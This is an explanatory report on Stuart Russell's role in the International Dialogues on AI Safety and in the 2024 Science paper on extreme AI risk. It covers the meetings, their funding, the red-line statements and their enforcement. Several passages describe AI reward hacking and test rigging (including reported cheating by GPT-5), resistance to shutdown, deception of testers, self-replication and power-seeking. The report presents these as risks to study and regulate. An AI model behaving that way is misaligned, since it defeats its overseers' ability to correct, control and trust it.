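# Stuart Russell and the international scientists' statements on extreme AI risk

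## How the scientists' meetings work and what Russell does in them

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which senior AI scientists and governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere discuss extreme risks from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Each meeting ends with a consensus statement, which the participants sign and publish in English and Chinese. There have been five meetings since October 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped found the series and has signed its statements. He and 24 co-authors also wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

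Russell was already unusually prominent in AI before the scientists' meetings began. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook since the 1990s, and he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He has long worried about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he argued that a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. He proposed building machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. By 2023 he had been warning publicly about loss of control for most of a decade.

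### The first meeting, at Ditchley Park

Russell convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who had founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the dates as 18–20 October.

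The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement on 31 October 2023 in a press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the next day. The timing was presumably deliberate, since one declared aim of the dialogue was to inform talks between governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley, as the two country houses are easy to confuse.

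FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, organised and facilitated the event, as its staff recount in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's own research centre, CHAI. Neither CHAI nor FAR.AI specified in its announcement what CHAI contributed.

Nineteen people signed, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions. The signatories ranged from the two Turing laureates to a doctoral student in Zurich, and included two of the event's organizers: Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, then a researcher on Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

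### From invitation to statement

The procedure has changed little since. It starts with invitations, and the organisers have published little about how they choose whom to invite. The closest thing to an explanation is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such events that Heide co-wrote, dated the same day as CHAI's press release. It recommends inviting people who are well connected to the groups the organisers hope to influence, will keep to the meeting's norms and can look past official positions. It also suggests inviting people from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between the United States and China. This is advice and not a record of what happened, but later signatories from Singapore and Ireland fit it.

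The participants then talk in private. In Beijing in March 2024, they spent the first day presenting safety research to one another and discussing possible regulation. The first day in Venice that September covered early-warning thresholds (capability levels at which stricter checks begin), government AI safety institutes, and ways to verify safety claims made by developers or states.

According to the International Dialogues on AI Safety website, the scientists in Beijing presented their proposal to outsiders on the second day, so they must have settled the substance of the text within about a day. That is very little time for two dozen people to agree on contentious wording. Either they draft quickly or somebody arrives with a draft, and the organisers have not explained which. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*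 (2026), the scientists and governance experts at the London meeting in April 2026 drafted and signed their declaration over three days.

The last step is to take the statement to people with power. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) reports that in Beijing the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. In Shanghai in 2025 they met officials and technology executives. On the second day in Venice, they were joined by policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement.

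The English and Chinese versions of the statements sometimes differ. In the English version from Ditchley, the signers believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese version has "will" instead of "may". The London texts, which appear side by side in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), differ in their numbers. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Tsinghua labels the English the original and the Chinese the official translation. These look like slips rather than negotiated differences, but the Ditchley one makes the signers' claim appear stronger in Chinese. Guest and colleagues had warned organisers about such language barriers and suggested shared glossaries of technical terms.

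| Meeting | Date | Host and partners | Theme | Signatories | Russell's recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | FAR.AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | Shared understanding of extreme risks, joint action | 19 | Co-convener, signatory |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI | Red lines for AI development | 24 or 25 | Signatory |
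| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, with the Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, verification | 31 to 33 | Named participant, signatory |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems, loss of control | 32 (mirrored list only) | Named participant, signatory (mirrored list only) |
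| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | No total in Tsinghua's accounts | Named signatory |

The ranges reflect untidy record-keeping. On the IDAIS website, labels beside each person's biography show which statements they signed, giving 20 names for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. The Oxford count includes one name that is not on CHAI's original list, Conor McGurk, one of the organisers. A mirrored copy of the site, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has a separate list under each statement. Its Beijing list omits McGurk, and its Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. The organisers' labels for Shanghai are plainly incomplete, since only one person has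 one. The figure of 32 comes from the mirrored copy alone and deserves less trust than the others.

### Who runs the dialogues and who pays

Heide and McGurk, who had led a team of engineers at Meta, developed the Ditchley meeting with FAR.AI and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning that an established charity houses a new one and handles its money. FAR.AI announced the completed separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), but another of its pages, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the split to the second half of 2024. The two organizations remain close, and Gleave sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

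The organisers say the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Its known funders are American philanthropies. Good Ventures lists two grants to the forum for AI policy work, totalling $1,167,513, both recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 specifically for the dialogues.

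Refusing lab money addresses the suspicion that companies are buying the conclusions, but people from companies still take part. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice. Refusing lab money also doesn't make the funding neutral between countries. Guest and colleagues, with a particular precedent in mind, recommend that organisers avoid funders with a party affiliation or a known hawkish or dovish stance.

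### Track II diplomacy and the Pugwash precedent

That precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 onwards to discuss controlling nuclear weapons. The conferences are the best-known case of track II diplomacy, which Guest and colleagues, following its original definition, describe as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" with the aim of easing a conflict. Participants may have links to their governments, but they speak for themselves. Nobody at an IDAIS meeting can commit their country to anything, unlike the heads of state who officially discussed AI during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

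IDAIS does not fit the definition perfectly, because one of the Venice signatories was a senior executive of Singapore's state media and technology regulator. Meetings that mix outside experts with officials attending unofficially are called "track 1.5", and the Venice meeting was somewhat like this.

The talks have no authority, but Guest and colleagues expect them to have influence, much of it in private, when participants speak to the institutions they belong to. Developers in each country may skip safety measures because they assume the other side will not reciprocate. A published warning signed by well-known scientists from both countries makes that assumption harder to hold.

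Participants need to be able to think aloud at these meetings. Drawing on studies of Pugwash and handbooks by track II practitioners, Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They also recommend shared meals and excursions, and smaller working groups when the main group gets stuck. Participants should understand how little influence some of their counterparts have at home, or they will feel betrayed when a counterpart's employer does the opposite of what was discussed. Above all, the meeting should feel like joint inquiry rather than negotiation.

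That last piece of advice does not fit IDAIS practice well. A group that must produce a signed text in two or three days is negotiating, at least over words, and the easiest way to agree is to be vague. Guest and colleagues raise the same problem about a survey of experts on good practice for AI labs, where abstract wording may have inflated the apparent consensus. The organisers have also not followed the suggestion to meet on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. They have held two meetings in China and three in Europe, which is more like taking turns.

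In Beijing, the signers cited the Cold War as a precedent, writing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again. Guest and colleagues, citing historical research, report that the Pugwash conferences contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Soviet participants at Pugwash were closer to their government than American participants were to theirs, and the same is probably true of Chinese participants in today's meetings. That can limit what they feel free to say, but it may also make them a better channel to their own officials.

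In other respects the comparison is weaker. Pugwash is decades old, and Chinese scientists had relatively little part in it. Most of the track II handbooks concern violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. Pugwash was also less successful than its admirers suggest. It took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans regarded as biased towards communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Scientists worried about nuclear weapons had to persuade governments, because states held the weapons. Private companies build most frontier AI, the few most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which helps explain why the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai sought out executives as well as officials.

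Guest and colleagues also think such dialogues can do harm. Talk of catastrophe can persuade listeners that AI is powerful and that they should get it first. Participants may leak technical insights, though Guest and colleagues consider this risk small because researchers already publish so freely. People who meet a rival country's scientists can also lose credibility at home.

### What the record shows about Russell

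Confidentiality helps such meetings work, but it also hides who did what in them. Russell's part in founding the series is well documented, and Tsinghua University's caption for the London group photograph lists him among the four "founding members" in the front row. The organisers' site lists him as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements and as a participant in Shanghai. Its account of the Beijing meeting mentions him only in the list of signatories.

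Russell has pursued the same cause outside the dialogues. The CDAC Network, an affiliate of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, says that in May 2024 he chaired the steering committee that created the association, a civil-society body.

One view from Ditchley is certainly Russell's own. In CHAI's press release, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying AI systems, and Russell added: "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Ditchley statement contains a similar demand, that developers of the most advanced models show regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross certain red lines (things an AI system must never do or be able to do). The press release gives as much reason to credit this passage to Bengio as to Russell. The order of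 names does not help either, because ITU cites the statement with Russell as first author, while CHAI lists Bengio first.

No published account identifies who drafted any passage of the five statements. This includes the demand, already in the Ditchley text, that developers and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It is also unclear whether Russell chose any of the invitees or was among those who spoke to Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai.

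## What the Science paper argues and proposes

Four days after the Ditchley meeting ended, Russell and his co-authors put a short paper online as a preprint, a draft released before a journal has accepted it. CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) gives the date as 24 October 2023. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI Safety Summit.

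All four conveners of the Ditchley meeting are among the paper's 25 authors. Bengio is listed first and Russell 22nd. Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Oxford and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, are listed last. They were also the two people available for interviews, according to the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), so they probably coordinated the work. Russell's place in the list gives little indication of what he wrote, but the references are more informative because at least four are to papers he co-wrote.

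The two versions differ mainly in their proposals for governments. The preprint already contained the one-third demand, legal liability for developers, licensing, and if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a named safety measure if a named capability appears in its models. For *Science* the authors added rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments from a developer that a system's risk is acceptably low. They had first wanted regulators to test advanced systems before deployment, but now wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of development. They also now wrote of halting development rather than pausing it.

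### From rapid progress to loss of control

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins by estimating from past data that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, while AI chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind a leading model grows about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The figure for algorithms comes from a study of computer vision, but the paper applies it to AI in general.

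The rest of the paper's case for rapid progress is extrapolation. It argues that technology companies have enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. A note compares Alphabet's $113.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022 with the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which it puts at between $50 million and somewhat over $100 million. But a company that can afford such a run may not want one, and a larger run may not improve ability proportionally. The paper adds that AI already helps with programming, data collection and chip design, so progress in AI speeds up further progress. It concludes that people should take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical domains within this decade or the next, a much weaker claim than a forecast and an easier one to defend.

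Companies were also developing autonomous systems, which use tools such as computers to act in the world and pursue goals, but they had made limited progress by 2024. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" cites a 2023 test by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, in which AI agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves without human help.

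An autonomous system could acquire unintended goals in two ways. First, developers train it by rewarding good results, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. If they reward a coding system for passing tests, they also reward it for rigging the tests. The evidence that this happens is strong and has grown since 2024. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had detected many cases of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.

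The other way is through situations that training never covered. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments the paper cites, trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned the wrong goal. This too is experimental evidence, though from a toy setting.

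The authors then argue that people may be unable to correct such a system. They suggest that it could gain people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world. They point out that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. They also cite "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell that gives a mathematical version of Russell's older argument about switching machines off.

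In that game a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human who may switch it off. The robot does not know exactly how valuable the action is to the human; call that value U. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human sometimes makes mistakes. This is a proof about an idealised machine. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the *Science* paper, says that some failures of this kind had so far appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments, so in 2024 this step of the argument was mostly extrapolation.

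People might also hand over control without any machine deceiving them. Companies, governments and armed forces may give autonomous systems important roles because the systems are efficient, and those that hold back may lose to rivals. The argument relies on ordinary observations about competition, and the paper does not measure how far this process had gone or how hard it would be to reverse.

### Research problems and the one-third demand

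The authors do not expect bigger models alone to solve these problems. They list nine research areas in two groups. They argue that without breakthroughs in the first group, developers must choose between building unsafe systems and falling behind less careful competitors. Progress in the second would help governments match rules to risks, or would limit the damage when other measures fail.

| Purpose | Research area | Problem |
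|---|---|---|
| Making AI reliably safe | Oversight and honesty | More capable systems can exploit weak supervision, for example with false but convincing answers |
| | Robustness | Systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and larger models do not always do better |
| | Interpretability | Researchers test large models by trial and error, without understanding their inner workings |
| | Inclusive development | Developers need ways to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations AI will affect |
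| | Emerging failures | Systems might take over the channel that delivers their reward, or exploit weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms |
| Governing AI and limiting damage | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests can reveal a capability but cannot reliably rule it out |
| | Tests of alignment (whether a system's goals match what people want) | A system might behave well only while someone is testing it |
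| | Risk assessment | Harm depends on how society uses a system as well as on what it can do |
| | Resilience | Defenders need tools against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns |

Russell had worked on robustness himself. He and others, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, had shown that a Go program stronger than any human could lose to a much weaker program trained to exploit its blind spots.

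The paper demands that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety, which covers these problems as well as ethical use generally. This demand first appeared publicly in the preprint, a week before CHAI released the Ditchley statement with the same figure. The paper supports it with an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

The estimate shows that safety is a small part of the field, but it counts papers rather than the spending that the demand concerns. Companies do not publish all their safety research, and a theoretical paper costs far less than an experiment on a large model. The authors also do not derive the figure of one third. They call it comparable to the funding for capabilities, although a company that met the demand exactly could still spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author then at the University of Toronto,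 said in the University of Oxford release that a third "should be the minimum".

Compliance would also be hard to check. Research that makes a model better at following instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count much of its ordinary product work as safety research. The paper does not specify whether the budget includes computing power. A funder who wanted to apply the demand would first have to decide what counts as safety research and whether to include computing power.

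### Rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, which makes it hard to agree on laws in advance. The paper proposes tying the laws to capability milestones, so that strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. Someone who doubts that dangerous systems are coming can accept such a rule because they would expect it to apply rarely.

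Regulators would need to be able to tell when a system has reached a milestone, so the paper calls for national institutions with technical expertise and far more money. The University of Oxford press release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Developers would have to register key information about frontier systems and report incidents, and governments would protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would get on-site, "white-box" access, which would let them examine a model's internal workings and train it further to see what it might be made to do. The paper proposes sparing small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from needless bureaucracy.

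Even good auditors can miss dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails at a dangerous task in a test may succeed with better tools or slightly different instructions. The paper therefore puts the burden of proving a frontier system safe on its developer, who knows it best. Like manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices, the developer would make a safety case that identifies hazards, describes the measures against them and shows that the system will not cross certain red lines. The claims in the case would have to be falsifiable. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts check the case, and hold the developer liable if the claims turned out to be false. A weak system would need only a simple case, because it can't do much harm.

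Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a very capable system. It would depend on tests of alignment, which the authors themselves describe as an unsolved research problem. If the standard of proof were high, requiring a safety case could amount to banning such systems until researchers developed those tests. Critics of regulation would count this against the proposal, but the authors would presumably accept it, since they want governments to be able to halt development.

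Developers would also be liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Because these measures take years to legislate, the authors ask companies to publish detailed if-then commitments in the meantime and let independent experts scrutinise them. Regulators could then turn the best commitments into standards for everybody.

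The paper gives no worked example of a milestone, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one in its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains the two conditions for what Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing the research rather than from, for example, extra computing power.

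Suppose a government adopted this threshold and required any developer above it to have a licence and an approved safety case before its next large training run. Below double speed, a developer would only have to keep measuring the pace. The requirement would take effect when the pace doubled, without a new vote in parliament, and would lapse if the pace dropped back.

Whether the rule would apply to Anthropic today depends on whether a regulator must prove that progress has doubled or Anthropic must prove that it has not. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already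 crossed the threshold. METR's range is too wide to prove either case, so the rule would apply only if the burden of proof fell on Anthropic.

### Russell's comments at publication

Russell was blunter in the University of Oxford release than the paper itself is. He said the paper calls for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". He found the complaint that regulation stifles innovation ridiculous, saying, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." He also called it reckless to increase AI capabilities before anyone understands how to make the systems safe.

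This fits Russell's statement after Ditchley that developers who cannot demonstrate safety should not build. But he left out the part of the plan that relies, for now, on companies' own promises.

His co-authors emphasised other things. Philip Torr of Oxford thought that one of the biggest immediate risks was governments and companies using AI to control society. Frank Hutter of Freiburg wanted more AI research, directed at safety, and easy access to less capable open-source systems. Sheila McIlraith of Toronto called for international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. They all signed the article, but none of these individual views, including Russell's, should be attributed to it. The press release also goes further than the article, with "a very real chance" of catastrophe where the article has only "could".

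### The premises in late 2026

AI systems have become far more autonomous since the paper appeared. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing experts on a set of tasks and fitting a curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment also led the 2023 test in which agents managed only the easiest tasks. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (about 4.3 months).

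The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and success criteria, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that a model can do any job for 27 hours. The human times are those of skilled people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues who know it well. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons measure what a system can do and provide no evidence on whether it would resist correction.

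The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, shows that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

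The writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. These findings weaken forecasts that AI will soon do years of human work unaided. They weaken the *Science* paper less, because it doesn't commit to such a schedule.

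The premise that AI speeds up AI research now has much better support. In 2024 the authors could cite only assistants that helped with parts of the work. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled and calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She treats capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms. If capability grows twice as fast while computing power grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times.

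Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Her estimate is sensitive to these assumptions, and she thinks much higher or lower figures are plausible.

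Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind the doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Under the *Science* paper's plan, regulators would require developers to give auditors such access, and would not have to depend on what a company chose to release.

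## What the dialogue statements demand, from Oxford to London

The Oxford statement, which the scientists signed at Ditchley Park in October 2023, is short but already contains most of the scheme. In the text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, governments would require developers to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers' information security and their models' safety. Developers would have to tell the authorities how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests and after release. This requirement is useful because a developer whose predictions keep failing does not understand its system, even if the test results look good.

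Under the Oxford statement, if a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The statement did not list the red lines or explain how anyone would find every copy of a model that people had already downloaded. Registration would lead only to the copies whose owners had obeyed the law. The London statement acknowledged in 2026 that open-weight releases, which let anyone run and alter a model, are irreversible.

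### The five red lines from Beijing

Five months after Ditchley, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed five red lines. The signers described the list as non-exhaustive and intended to extend it.

| Red line | What it forbids | Wording that needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system being able to copy or improve itself, or create others at least about as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | "explicit human approval" |
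| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's own power and influence | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | A system being able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "autonomously", "serious" |
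| Deception | A system being able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines | "consistently" |

The statement's red line on deception covers only deception about the other four lines, so a system that bluffs at poker doesn't cross it. The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the line more broadly, as a ban on systems that can deceive their creators.

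The line refers back to the other four because regulators would enforce them largely by testing. A system that could hide its skill at hacking, or behave well only during tests, would pass every test and make those four lines useless. Regulators would have to test for deception too, but a sufficiently deceptive system could hide that ability as well. They would therefore need evidence that does not depend on the system's behaviour, such as an examination of its internal workings.

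The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, whereas the line on power seeking concerns what it does. A model that can hack a bank but always refuses to would cross the cyberattack line as written, even inside a locked laboratory. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, treats red lines as limits on harmful uses by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI. On that reading, the same model would be acceptable as long as it never attacked anyone and nobody could make it do so.

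For enforcement, the Beijing signers wanted each government to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Governments would also adopt requirements in line with a global standard. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and only countries that passed would get access to global markets.

The auditors would inspect governments, and each government would police its own developers, which is less intrusive than sending foreign inspectors into companies. But the threat of losing foreign customers works only on developers that want to sell abroad. It would do little to stop an army from building a model for its own use, or a company from keeping a model in-house to speed up its research. It would also be weak against the United States and China, which have the leading developers and very large home markets.

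### Preparedness, assurance and verification in Venice

The Venice meeting in September 2024 focused on how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to the organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most detailed of the first three and makes three main proposals.

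Emergency preparedness agreements come first. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and the authorities would meet in an international body and draw up a global contingency plan. They would agree on minimum measures, including model registration, incident reporting and tripwires (warning signs that set off a planned response). Later the body could set verification standards, with access to markets again as the incentive. In the longer term the signers wanted an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not describe how it would work.

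The second proposal is a safety assurance framework built on early-warning thresholds, which mark the point where a model may be approaching a red line. Limited testing is enough for models below the thresholds, but developers must submit a safety case for models above them. The Venice signers define a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They also suggest giving engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the one doctors have.

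The third proposal is research on ways for a state to verify a developer's claims, and eventually another state's, without learning their secrets. The signers mention independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might, for example, record how much computing a training run used, so that inspectors could check it against the developer's declaration. The signers wanted funding for this research to grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development.

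The scientists rightly presented all this as research still to do. They pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible before, but AI is harder to inspect than many weapons. A missile silo is large and stays where it is, while someone can copy a trained model onto a few disks.

### One model's path through the framework

Suppose a company plans to train a model that may turn out to be good at hacking. The planned run exceeds the computing threshold, so the company registers it with its national authority before training starts.

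In an invented example, an authority sets the red line for cyberattacks at an unaided attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. An early-warning threshold just short of that line would be useless, because a model could cross both between two tests. If the tests were three months apart and hacking ability grew as fast as METR found for software tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 1.8-fold between tests. If the tests also missed half of the model's real ability, the threshold would have to be 40 ÷ (1.8 × 2), or about 11 hours.

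Halfway through training, the model passes 11 hours, and the company has to write a safety case. In it, the company estimates the chance that someone will use the model for a serious attack and argues that this chance is acceptably low. The argument relies on assumptions, such as that only customers with a verified identity can use the model and that the model has no direct access to the internet. The company also has to describe its own incentives and who is accountable for safety.

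Independent auditors then examine the company's staff, systems and records. Under the IDAIS text from Venice, states "should" mandate regular testing and outside audits, but they only "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment, so a lenient country might let training continue without that approval.

After release, the company monitors the model's behaviour automatically, reports incidents to a central database and discloses when critical systems start to rely on the model. Software also checks that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. When a customer connects the model to the open internet, the check fails and the software shuts the model down safely. If the model had already attacked somebody, the national authority would alert its counterparts abroad, and under the Oxford demand the company would have to terminate every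 copy.

This works reasonably well until the model can manage a 40-hour attack. After that, the company can still argue that its controls will keep the model from attacking, but not that the model lacks the ability. The Venice statement asks developers to show that their systems "will not cross red lines" and refers to the Beijing list, which defines the cyberattack line by ability. It therefore leaves open whether safeguards count towards meeting the requirement. If they do, the framework allows dangerous models under strict precautions; otherwise, it bans them.

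### Shanghai and the claim that the problem has arrived

The earlier statements described loss of control mainly as a future danger. In July 2025 the signers in Shanghai said that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) treats this change as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive signed the statement.

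A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. The signers backed their claim with examples and case studies. These are good evidence that some systems undermine control under some conditions, which is all the signers claimed, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The Shanghai statement repeats the demand for safety assurance from developers and adds two others. The first is for verifiable global red lines on behaviour, meaning actions that AI must never take, whereas the Beijing wording emphasised abilities. An action is easier to define than an ability, and outsiders can sometimes observe it. But a rule about actions may catch a dangerous system only after it has acted, so regulators would still need early-warning thresholds based on ability.

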